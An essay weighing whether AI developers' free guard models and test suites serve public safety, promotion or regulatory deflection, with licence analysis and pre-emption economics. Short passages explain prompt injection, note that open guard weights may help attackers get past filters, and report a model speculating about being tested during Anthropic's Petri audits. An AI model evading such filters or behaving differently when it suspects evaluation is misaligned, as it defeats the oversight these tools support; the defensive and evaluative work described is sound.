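# Free safety tools from AI developers: public good, marketing or safety-washing?

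## What safety tools do AI developers give away, and what is in dispute?

Companies that build large AI models also publish software for making AI applications safer, much of it free. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba, OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral have all done so since December 2023. The best-known tools are guard models, which read a user's message or another model's reply and label it safe or unsafe under a written policy. They usually have open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and run them on their own machines, subject to its licence. The tools are for deployers, the organisations that build or run an application on an AI model, whether or not they made the model.

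People disagree about what these releases accomplish. Defenders say they give small companies protection that those companies could not have built themselves. Critics suspect that the releases mainly spread the developer's own products and give it something to show regulators.

### How a guard model works

A small pet-supply shop that wants a chatbot on its website might rent or download a language model, rather than train one, and run a guard model next to it. Suppose a customer asks how to buy a tiger in America. The shop's software first sends the question and the shop's written policy to the guard model, which outputs "safe" because asking about tigers breaks no rule. The chatbot then writes a reply telling the customer to go to the zoo and steal one. Before showing the reply, the software sends the whole conversation to the guard model again, with an instruction to classify the chatbot's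 part. The guard model outputs "unsafe" and a code for criminal planning, and the customer never receives the reply.

The tiger and both verdicts come from *Llama Guard* by Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers described their first guard model; the pet shop is invented. Each check has four parts: numbered categories of violation, with a plain description of what is and is not acceptable in each; an instruction about whose messages to classify; the conversation; and the required format of the answer. Because the verdict starts with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe", software can also use the probability of that token as a score. The shop can then set its own cut-off. A stricter cut-off blocks more bad replies but also more harmless ones.

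The deployer decides what happens after a verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a more recent open guard model, lists blocking the message, routing it elsewhere, logging it, escalating it and sending it for further review as options. In *Llama Guard*, a documentation page for developers, Mozilla.ai describes a small program around Meta's model that turns the verdict into a true-or-false value and a list of violated categories. A developer still has to write the code that acts on that value before the guard model protects anyone.

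The second check is there because a guard that screens only incoming messages has no access to the chatbot's replies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) starts from this limit and presents a guard that scores a reply token by token as the chatbot produces it, so that the deployer can cut the reply off partway. After conventional training, the guard had learned to classify the user's question instead of the reply, and it handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies correctly. Correcting this took a further round of training on about 106,000 purpose-made replies. Adding a second check therefore helps only if its verdict really depends on the reply.

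A guard model has to learn to apply the policy it is given. To teach this, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that a training example violated from the policy and changed the example's label to "safe". A model that had only memorised which topics are bad would get those examples wrong. They trained the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, on 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies that Meta's in-house testers had labelled. Some categories had little data, with only 89 prompts under suicide and self-harm, against 3,915 under criminal planning.

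The written policy matters because different deployers need different policies. The French developer Mistral AI points out in *Introducing Shieldstral* that the same content can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. Older content filters gave deployers little control over the policy. Inan and colleagues reviewed three that were available only as online services: Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. They objected that each enforced one fixed policy, that customers could not retrain any of them, and that none treated the user's messages and the AI's replies as separate problems.

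### Test suites and agent-security software

Two other kinds of free tool often arrive in the same announcement as a guard model, and they do different jobs.

A test suite is a collection of tasks and scoring programs that developers run on a model to find out how it behaves. It produces a score but doesn't block anything. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced Llama Guard and a test suite called CyberSec Eval, which measures how often a language model suggests insecure code and how readily it complies with requests to help with cyberattacks. The pet shop might check published scores when choosing a chat model, but it would have little use for the suite itself.

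Agent-security software protects AI agents, which are models that act through other programs, for instance by running code or sending email. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) presents LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guard models and other checks to catch prompt injection, insecure code and risky plug-ins. Nvidia's NOOA is a framework for building agents whose behaviour is easier to test, trace and audit.

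The three kinds of tool overlap. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, is a classifier like Llama Guard, but it detects attacks on the model rather than harmful topics. Still, each kind needs different evidence. Evaluating a guard model requires knowing what it catches and what it wrongly blocks. A test suite is useful only if someone changes a model, or decides not to use one, because of a score. Agent-security software has to withstand people who are trying to get around it.

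### The main releases, 2023 to 2026

- 7 December 2023: Meta launched Purple Llama, an umbrella project that began with the first Llama Guard and CyberSec Eval.
- 31 July 2024: Google released ShieldGemma, a set of guard models in three sizes. As Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explained in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, it covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content.
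- 21 October 2024: IBM (2024) announced Granite 3.0, its third generation of language models. The family included guard models under the name Granite Guardian, in sizes of 2 and 8 billion parameters, as AI News (2024) reported the same day.
- 29 April 2025: Meta released Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well as text, together with LlamaFirewall and the fourth version of CyberSec Eval.
- 23 September 2025: Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2025), released Qwen3Guard, the first guard model in the Qwen family.
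- 29 October 2025: OpenAI published two guard models that apply whatever policy the deployer supplies, in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).
- 4 June 2026: Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety came out. It covers text and images in 12 languages, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that sells access to many companies' models.
- 27 July 2026: Nvidia and more than a hundred other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build and share open security tools. The date comes from a founding member's statement, the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).
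- 4 August 2026: Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters, and presented it as the work of an alliance member.

Most of these developers made their guard model by retraining one of their own general models: Llama Guard came from Llama 2, ShieldGemma from Gemma 2, Qwen3Guard from Qwen3, and gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss. Several also announced the guard alongside another release they wanted developers to try. Google launched ShieldGemma with a new small Gemma model, and Meta launched Llama Guard 4 with a free preview of the Llama API, its rival to other companies' model services.

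That service was available only as a limited preview at the time. The pattern proves little on its own, since a company that needs a base for a guard model will naturally use its own model. NVIDIA is also an exception to the pattern, because it built one of its image-reading guard models on Google's Gemma 3.

### Where the word safety-washing comes from

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. "Ethics washing" came between the two and describes companies that talk about ethics more than they practice it. DataEthics.eu, a European site on data ethics, accuses Meta of ethics washing, citing as an example a 2018 conference session on how Facebook built AI with "privacy and ethics by design".

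The AI safety community took up the word "safetywashing" after Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The word may be older, as one commenter on the post remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Scholl's model case was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the land and millions on advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted money and attention, more people would have reason to pass their projects off as helpful to the field. In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) listed tactics, including conflating safety with other qualities that people like in an AI, and warned of a false sense of security.

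Broadly, safety-washing means presenting an activity as a contribution to safety in order to gain more trust, or avoid more scrutiny, than the activity justifies. This is much harder to establish than greenwashing, because outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions but there is no agreed unit for safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, for gains in general capability presented as progress in safety. To measure this, they collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They condensed these into one capability score per model by taking the first principal component, the direction along which the models differ most. Then they computed how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark followed the ranking on capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of how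 well a chatbot's answers please a judge. Many other safety benchmarks also tracked capability closely, so a developer could raise its "safety" results just by training a bigger model.

This finding does not apply to free guard models. A guard model is a separate product with its own job, so a developer can release one without presenting a smarter chatbot as a safety advance. A release could avoid safety-washing as Ren and colleagues define it and still earn its maker more trust than it deserves.

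Critics have made similar charges against open releases, though mostly against the general models. The Decoder reported in 2024 that Mark Surman, the head of the Mozilla Foundation, had warned of "open-washing", and that critics suspected Meta of seeking the EU AI Act's exceptions for open-source models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) contains a more structural complaint that volunteers who write tools and evaluations believe they are building shared infrastructure, while much of the value goes to large firms.

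Few critics address guard models directly, and those who do tend to fault the product or its governance. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained in *Announcing Purple Llama* that Meta's materials mentioned prompt injection only once and described it wrongly. Fortune (2025) reported the worry that attackers can more easily find ways past a guard model if they have its weights. Pistilli and Kaffee, in *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, welcomed gpt-oss-safeguard on behalf of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but noted that OpenAI had kept its own safety policies private and called for governance "beyond corporate stewardship". None of this is a developed argument that free guard models are safety-washing. That argument mostly extends, by analogy, what people have said about open models.

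### Three claims

It helps to break the dispute into three claims, because each concerns a different group of people.

The promotion claim is that a release serves mainly to spread the developer's own models or products. TechCrunch's report *Google releases new ‘open’ AI models with a focus on safety*, which covered the ShieldGemma launch, described the Gemma series as an effort to build goodwill among developers. If the claim is right, releases should influence which products deployers choose. For example, a pet shop that installs a company's guard model might later pick the same company's chat model.

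The deflection claim is that developers release free tools to weaken or delay regulation or outside scrutiny, with officials and the public as the audience. Free tools can count in a company's favour. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the US government, and it gave Nvidia its mark for advancing safety research because of an open-source toolkit for safer chatbots. This does not show that Nvidia published the toolkit to earn such credit, or that any rule became weaker as a result.

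The claimed benefit of a release is that it leaves deployers and their users safer than they would otherwise have been. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to expect this. Most closed models that companies rent out over the internet come with some built-in filtering, but a deployer who downloads an open model has to assemble its own from tools that often duplicate one another or do not fit together. The group included staff of Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, which all publish such tools, as well as academics and independent researchers. ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, argues in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that anyone can now study a kind of model that a leading developer relies on. A downloadable guard model comes close to what economists call a public good, which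 many people can use at once without using it up and nobody is kept from using. How close it comes depends partly on its licence.

The benefit of releasing a guard model depends on what would have happened without the release. If a pet shop would have installed another free model that worked just as well, the release did nothing for its customers, however much harm the model prevents.

All three claims can be true of the same release, even if the company is sincere. Suppose the shop had no filter before, and the guard model now stops replies that would have hurt someone. The shop's developer is pleased with it and moves the chatbot to the same company's chat model. A year later, the company's lobbyist tells a legislature that thousands of small businesses already have free protection and that a new law is unnecessary.

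Meta presented Purple Llama as a way to help deployers, encourage the use of open models and respond to the US government's concerns. It promised to "level the playing field" for developers, cited more than 100 million downloads of its Llama models, and said the tools would help address risks named in the White House commitments. The newsroom version of the announcement, *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, states that the project's purpose is to build trust in the developers who use open models. The announcement is weak evidence of the tools' effects, but it does show that Meta saw no conflict between these aims.

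So evidence for one claim does not refute another. A study showing that Llama Guard catches most harmful messages would not settle whether Meta's lobbyists cite the tool. Proof that ShieldGemma brought customers to Gemma would not show that those customers' users are less safe. Promotion and benefit may even go together, since a guard model that works badly is poor advertising. Deflection is less tied to quality, because an official may give a company credit for a tool without learning how well it works.

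The claims can conflict only over the word "mainly" in the promotion claim. If a release helped deployers a great deal and did almost nothing for its maker's sales, it would be odd to say that it served mainly as promotion. Making that comparison requires an estimate of both effects for the same release. The charge of safety-washing also compares two effects, the trust a company gains and the safety it provides. Scholl illustrated this with the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. The signs probably help the environment a little, and hotels might care less about the water if it were cheaper.

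## How can a free safety tool promote its maker's models?

A company that gives away a guard model doesn't save money by doing so, as a hotel does when it asks guests to reuse towels, and it still has to pay the people who built the model. Economists faced the same puzzle around 2000, when large companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could copy for free. Their main answer was that a free product can help sell another.

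### Complements

Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. In Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky notes that when flights to Miami get cheaper, more people need hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains when the products its customers buy alongside its own are as cheap as possible. In Spolsky's account, Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, and IBM paid to develop open source programs because it was becoming a consulting firm.

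Spolsky counts the time it takes to set up a product and get used to it as part of its price. In that sense, no guard model is quite free. The pet shop has to rent a machine to run the model and pay someone to connect it to the chatbot.

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, the economists Lerner and Tirole (2002) gave two conditions under which a company profits from releasing its code. The release must raise the company's profit on a complementary product or service, and the increase must exceed what the company could have earned by selling the code. A company can meet the second condition most easily if it is too small to compete in the market for the released product or has fallen behind in that market. Lerner and Tirole compared the strategy to giving away razors to sell blades, and in a footnote they mentioned public relations as another possible motive.

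Guard models and chat models are complements, but a free guard does not necessarily favour its maker's own chat model. Rented closed models usually come with filtering, so a free guard mainly makes open models more attractive, whichever company makes them. Llama Guard removes an objection to using Meta's Llama models, but also to using open models from Mistral and Alibaba. Meta's gain depends on how much of the new demand goes to Llama.

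Meta also gave Llama away, so promoting it could make money only indirectly. One possible route is influence over standards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that companies releasing open-weight models often see their frameworks become industry standards, citing Llama as an example. Nvidia's case is simpler because it sells chips and can profit from a guard model whoever made it. That would explain why it built one of its guards on Google's Gemma and hosts Meta's Llama Guard 4 on its own service.

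### Private gain and public benefit from one act

Economists call it joint production when one process yields two outputs, as raising sheep yields wool and meat. A free safety tool can likewise yield both profit for its maker and protection for other people.

Suppose a guard model costs 2 million dollars to build. It earns its maker 3 million in profit from extra use of the maker's chat model. By preventing harm, it also benefits outsiders by 10 million. The table compares this tool with two others, using invented figures in millions of dollars.

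| Tool | Cost | Maker's extra profit on its chat model | Gain to outsiders | Maker's net result | Everyone's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, and sells the chat model | 2 | 3 | 10 | +1 | +11 |
| Useless, but sells the chat model | 2 | 3 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Very useful, but sells nothing | 2 | 0 | 30 | −2 | +28 |

The first two tools earn their maker the same amount, so its profit can't be used to tell whether a tool protects anyone. Profit alone doesn't make the first tool safety-washing, since outsiders do gain 10 million. Whether it is safety-washing depends on how much credit the maker receives. If customers and officials treat the maker as though it had given away 50 million dollars' worth of protection, it has gained trust it didn't earn, even if it lost money on the tool. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) similarly describes "open washing" as selective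 disclosure that improves a company's reputation without making it more accountable.

Profit affects which tools exist. A company that considered only its own profit would build the useless tool and not the very useful one. Lerner and Tirole expected a milder form of this problem in open source. They thought that because a firm gets only part of the benefit of its spending, corporate subsidies would stay limited unless the firms that benefit organised a consortium.

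Two corrections could shrink the total in the first row. If the extra 3 million came from customers who left a rival, and the rival lost the same amount, the total falls to 8 million. If outsiders would otherwise have installed an equally good free guard, their 10 million also disappears. The total is then a loss of 2 million, though the maker still gains 1 million.

### Widder, West and Whittaker on "open" AI

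In August 2023 David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker published *Open (for Business)*, a paper on how openness in AI relates to the power of large companies. It covers AI systems in general and came out a few months before the first Llama Guard.

Their argument starts from a difference between AI and ordinary software. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, which she helps to run, West explained that open source software came with principles that let people inspect the code, change it and use it widely without paying. Having the code was often enough to build a competing program. AI systems also need specialised and costly resources, and a few large companies hold most of them, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023). A course page at Aalborg University lists the bottlenecks as computing power, the cost of preparing data, and corporate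 capture of the idea of openness. So people who download a model can build on it, but few have the resources to train its successor.

A company that gives a model away may gain from what outsiders build with it. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) reports the criticism that firms pose as patrons of a digital commons while hoping to strengthen their own position by setting standards and collecting outsiders' improvements.

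The argument only partly fits guard models. Almost no one could have trained Llama 2 from scratch, but Meta turned it into Llama Guard with about 14,000 labelled examples, and a university group or small company could collect that many too. They would still depend on someone else for the base model. There is also less reason to worry about Meta setting the standard for what counts as harmful, because most of the 14 harm categories in recent versions of Llama Guard come from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added only one.

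Replies to this kind of argument usually consider the layers of the industry separately. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) concedes that open models are unlikely to reduce a few companies' dominance in computing and chips, but argues that they may increase competition elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* expects more competition among companies that build applications, since small developers get technology they could not afford to create, but calls the effect on companies that build models uncertain. There is also some market evidence that open and closed models compete. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace in which the balance between the two shifted with their relative prices and abilities.

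Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. Anthropic sells only closed models, so this concession runs against its commercial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. But Amodei was also answering accusations of wanting a ban, after Anthropic was the only leading lab that declined to sign an open letter against restricting open-weight models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported.

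I find the critics' and defenders' positions easier to reconcile than their tone suggests.

The replies do not rebut the point about chips and data, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) adds that expertise also creates hierarchies among users of open models. But a pet shop works in the layer where openness helps most. The claim that a free safety tool promotes its maker's models also does not depend on everything Widder, West and Whittaker assert, since Meta could win users through Llama Guard without gaining any power over the market.

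### Six ties between a tool and its maker

If a free guard makes every open model more attractive, its maker has a reason to tie the guard to its own products. It can do so in at least six ways:

- Base model: Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of its general models. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* explains that Meta removed the sixteen specialised "experts" in each of the relevant layers and kept the one they share. A team that has learned to run the guard has a head start in running Llama 4.
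- Licence: the terms of use can oblige deployers to advertise the maker or restrict what they do with the tool.
- Hosted service: the maker can offer the guard through its own paid service, next to its chat models. OpenAI has passed up this tie for the gpt-oss models from which it made its guards, which OpenAI does not serve through its own interface for developers.
- Documentation: Meta's *Llama Protections* presents the tools as parts of "the Llama system" and sends readers to Llama's code collection for an example. In OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), the company offers free safety policies formatted as prompts for its own guard model.
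- Branding: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard all carry the name of a general model.
- Launch date: a guard that comes out with a new chat model shares its publicity.

A deployer can ignore a name or a sample program. The licence is harder to ignore.

### What the licences require

Meta releases its guard models under the licence of the Llama generation they belong to. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers two versions of Llama Guard 3, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) covers Llama Guard 4. Their main terms are the same:

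- Anyone who offers a product or service containing the model must "prominently display 'Built with Llama'" on a related website or in similar material.
- Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama".
- Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the version came out need a separate licence, "which Meta may grant to you in its sole discretion".
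- Any goodwill from a deployer's use of the Llama name "will inure to the benefit of Meta".
- The licence ends if the deployer sues anyone on the ground that Llama infringes its intellectual property.

On a plain reading, the pet shop would have to display "Built with Llama" even if its chatbot ran on a Mistral model and only the filter came from Meta. Customers would probably think the label referred to the chatbot. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* accepts a mention in the first few sentences of an "about" page but rejects one at the end of a four-page article, so a footnote would not be enough. This labelling requirement is the clearest promotional tie in any of the releases.

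The user limit, by contrast, affects only a handful of very large companies. Fortune (2023) described the same clause in the Llama 2 licence as a move to lock out rivals and pointed to TikTok's owner. The limit does not affect the small deployers whom defenders of free tools have in mind.

Other licence terms do limit protection. The Llama 2 licence, which Meta (2023) applied to the first Llama Guard, forbade using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. A company that used Llama Guard's outputs to remove harmful text from its own chat model's training data would seem to have broken that rule. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed such uses, subject to the naming rule.

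Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle more than text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Llama Guard 4 reads images, so this restriction appears to cover it. If so, a pet shop in Lyon could use another firm's product that contains Llama Guard 4 but could not install the model itself, which leaves the model well short of a public good.

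Meta's test suites carry no such conditions. A copy of the Purple Llama project page on the software index Ecosyste.ms lists CyberSec Eval and Code Shield, a filter for insecure code, under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice and licence text. OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly as permissive. It has no user limit and no rule about slogans or names, but users must keep existing notices and mark the files they change. It also gives users a licence to any patents involved. Users who sue over patents in the software lose that patent licence but can keep using the code under copyright.

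Both companies gave their guard model the same licence as its base model, so neither seems to have designed terms specially for a safety tool. Still, Meta owned Llama and could have made an exception for Llama Guard. Whatever Meta's reasons, deployers of Llama Guard have to advertise Llama, while gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no similar requirement to advertise OpenAI.

### Release dates

The next table compares six guard models with the general model that each was built from or announced with.

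| Guard model | Released | Related model launch | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 December 2023 | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 142 days |
| ShieldGemma | 31 July 2024 | New small Gemma 2 model, 31 July 2024 | Same day |
| Granite Guardian | 21 October 2024 | Granite 3.0, 21 October 2024 | Same day |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29 April 2025 | Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | 24 days |
| Qwen3Guard | 23 September 2025 | Qwen3, April 2025 | About 5 months |
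| gpt-oss-safeguard | 29 October 2025 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Almost 3 months |

Three of the six guards came out within a month of the related model, and the other three took from almost three months to five months. A company that wanted publicity for a new chat model would release a guard on the same day, and so would a company that cared only about safety, because deployers need the guard as soon as they start using the model. Anyone who adopted Llama 4 on its first day waited more than three weeks for the matching guard.

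New models also require guards to check new kinds of content. According to Meta's project page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the Llama Guard 3 models support abilities introduced with Llama 3.2, including reasoning about images. An older, text-only guard would miss a harmful picture. For these reasons, the dates are poor evidence about motive. Internal plans showing that a company held back a finished guard until a product launch would be much better evidence.

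### Using a guard with another company's chatbot

A guard model reads text, and which company's model wrote that text makes little difference. The pet shop can put Llama Guard in front of a chatbot from OpenAI or Google. Some deployers may not need a chatbot. OpenAI suggests using gpt-oss-safeguard to find video-game forum posts that discuss cheating, or fake reviews on a shopping site. For those deployers the guard does not complement a chat model, and OpenAI has no obvious sale to gain from them.

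Rival companies also distribute one another's guards. NVIDIA has hosted Llama Guard 4 since May 2025, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. The maker also does not automatically learn anything from a download. Meta says it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model that someone else runs, unless that person shares them.

This is good evidence against lock-in, which would make it hard or expensive for deployers to leave. It is weaker evidence against promotion, because a company that wants its name to spread should welcome other distributors. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, for example, includes the words "Built with Llama".

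Switching has also become easier. Mozilla.ai publishes any-guardrail, a free library that gives different guard models a common interface. A program sends it plain text and receives a verdict in a standard format, so a developer can replace one guard with another without rewriting the rest of the application. Spolsky argued that even free software is not a true commodity as long as switching takes any effort or money. A library like this brings guard models closer to being commodities. That might please makers of chat models, since cheap, interchangeable guards help sell chat models, but all of these makers would benefit.

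The guards are not fully interchangeable. Mozilla.ai deliberately leaves Llama Guard 4 out of its library, partly because the library's text-only interface can't pass it images. Developers have to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama Guard 3. The library also returns no score for that model, so a developer who had set their own cut-off would have to work around the common format. Most importantly, two guards may enforce different policies, which is why Meta published no comparison of Llama Guard 4 with competitors' models, according to the description on NVIDIA's page. Replacing one guard with another may take a programmer an hour, but somebody then has to check which messages the new one blocks.

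### Anthropic's Petri

Companies do not release safety tools only to promote open models. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and does not publish their weights, yet in October 2025 it released Petri, a free test suite. In Petri, one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user. The model under test responds, and a third model, the judge, scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Petri works with models from any major developer, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has used it.

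Anthropic could still gain from Petri, because the post that launched the free tool also reported a good result for Anthropic's own model. In Anthropic's trial of 14 models on 111 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation very provisional and warned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

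Petri can also raise demand for Claude directly. The sample commands in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* use Claude models as auditor and judge and an OpenAI model as the target, so someone who copies them pays Anthropic for two of the three models. A full run covers more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each and, according to the documentation, produces a noticeable bill. Users can switch models by changing a name in the command, so the sample ties them to Claude much less than a licence term would. But Petri fits Spolsky's definition of a complement better than Llama Guard does, because the free tool needs a paid model to run.

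Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, publishes the documentation because Anthropic handed Petri over to it in 2026. Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral and credible. Outsiders have more reason to believe a company's promise to treat a shared project fairly once somebody else is in charge. Lerner and Tirole had described the underlying problem in 2002. When Netscape opened part of its browser's code in 1998, programmers were wary of contributing because its proposed licence would have let it turn their contributions back into a private product.

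## Do developers cite these tools when they argue against regulation?

Netscape needed to win over programmers. The deflection claim concerns officials, and whether developers use free tools to weaken or delay regulation.

Meta came close to this in a March 2024 filing to a US government agency, where it cited Llama Guard and Purple Llama and also argued against binding rules. Judging whether the tools could have done harm there requires some understanding of how voluntary action can stop a law, which economists worked out for pollution in the 1990s.

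### How voluntary action can stop a law

Economists call it pre-emption when companies restrain themselves just enough that nobody finds it worthwhile to push for a law. (In US politics, the word usually means a federal law overriding state laws.) *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) models pre-emption as a three-stage game.

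Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Members of the public see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort, because people have to learn about the problem, agree on a demand and lobby against companies that are lobbying too. Finally, the companies make and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

In simplified notation, let V be the voluntary protection and U(V) its value to the public. If the public campaigns, it ends up with total protection T(V), which is V plus whatever the law adds, and it pays a campaign cost C. The public stays at home when

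U(V) ≥ U(T(V)) − C.

Companies that want to avoid a law look for the smallest V that meets this condition. They offer it if it costs them less than the law and the lobbying would.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without any voluntary action, a campaign would cost the public 4 million dollars and win a law worth 10 million, for a net gain of 6 million. Suppose also that each million dollars' worth of voluntary protection adds 200,000 dollars to the total value of protection after a campaign. The smallest voluntary offer that would keep the public from campaigning is then worth 7.5 million. Campaigning on top of that offer would raise the total to 11.5 million, but subtracting the 4 million cost would leave the public with the same 7.5 million. The public gets less protection than the law would have given it, but it is 1.5 million better off than if it had campaigned with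 no voluntary protection in place.

Maxwell and colleagues proved more generally that if companies pre-empt a law through voluntary action, both they and the public do better than if the companies had done nothing and the two sides had fought over the law. The proof assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Under that assumption, voluntary action leaves the public better off even if it fights for the law, and it would only choose not to fight if that were at least as good.

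Voluntary action can leave the public worse off if it weakens the public's threat to fight for regulation. Suppose officials see a voluntary programme, conclude that the problem is mostly solved, and would now give a campaign only 6 million dollars' worth of protection in total. After costs, a campaign would leave the public with 2 million, so companies need to offer only 2 million. The public ends up with 2 million instead of 6 million.

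The cost of campaigning also matters. If campaigning cost 12 million, nobody would campaign for a law worth 10 million, so companies would have no reason to offer anything. If it cost 1 million, companies would have to offer 11.25 million. That is more than the law would deliver, so they might prefer the law.

Improving on the outcome of a lobbying fight is also a fairly low standard. Maxwell and colleagues found that lobbying produces weaker pollution rules than would be best for everyone, partly because a large public organises less well than a few companies.

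### Evidence from other industries

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on seventeen toxic chemicals whose release US law did not limit at the time. Between 1987 and 1992, industry cut its releases of these chemicals by 40%. The economists used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups. This supports the idea that companies act when they fear a law, but it does not show that their action prevented one.

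*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Guard models mostly come from individual companies, although the Nvidia-led alliance of July 2026 is a step towards joint action.

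Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists behind the theory, describes an example of such a programme from the chemical industry in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, a survey found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as they trusted tobacco companies. The industry's trade association then made all its members join a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. A former president of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate". Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide used its membership as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

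Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In Lyon's account, this signalled to governments that a ban would be affordable, and by 1990 they had agreed to a complete phase-out. DuPont gained most from it, because it was ahead in making substitutes. A free guard model could have the same effect, since a legislature can more easily require a filter on every chatbot for children if small companies can download one for free.

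Guard models fit the theory imperfectly, because it describes companies that bind themselves to cut their own pollution. A company that publishes a guard model may not have changed its own product at all. It is more like a chemical company that gives free water filters to people downstream and can stop doing so. The filters protect the people who install them, but an official who counts them as pollution cuts may underestimate the need for a law.

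### Meta's filing of March 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful AI models with open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the study. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments.

Meta mentions its safety tools several times in its 48-page comment. In the introduction, it lists safeguards such as Llama Guard among the things that make its releases responsible, and writes that they raise safety "when combined with our models". Later, answering a question about testing, it presents Purple Llama as a major step towards shared safety tools. It says it used the CyberSec Eval test suite to find and reduce risks in Code Llama, its programming model, before release, and that other developers can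 use both CyberSec Eval and Llama Guard.

Meta mentioned the tools again when NTIA asked whether a developer can regain control of weights that have already spread. It replied that it knew of no method that determined and well-resourced people could not overcome. It wrote that it therefore assesses models before release and learns from outside developers afterwards. It applies what it learns to later models and to tools like Purple Llama, which developers can add to the systems they run.

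In the same filing, Meta said it was "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks" while experts disagreed about how to measure risk. It warned that early requirements would lock in unreliable tests and make models harder to compare. It asked the government to build agreement around voluntary frameworks, including the White House commitments, "rather than look to implement hard law at this time". It also opposed restrictions on open weights, arguing mainly that other countries would take the lead from America.

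Meta did support federal legislation to develop common standards. It also accepted that all developers should have the same minimum privacy duties, and wanted a higher standard for government uses such as law enforcement.

Meta never writes in the filing that Llama Guard makes a law unnecessary. Most of its case against restrictions would hold without the passages on safety tools, because it relies on economic competition, national security, the value of outside scrutiny and the risk that closed models will leak anyway. The filing's closing recommendations don't mention Llama Guard or Purple Llama.

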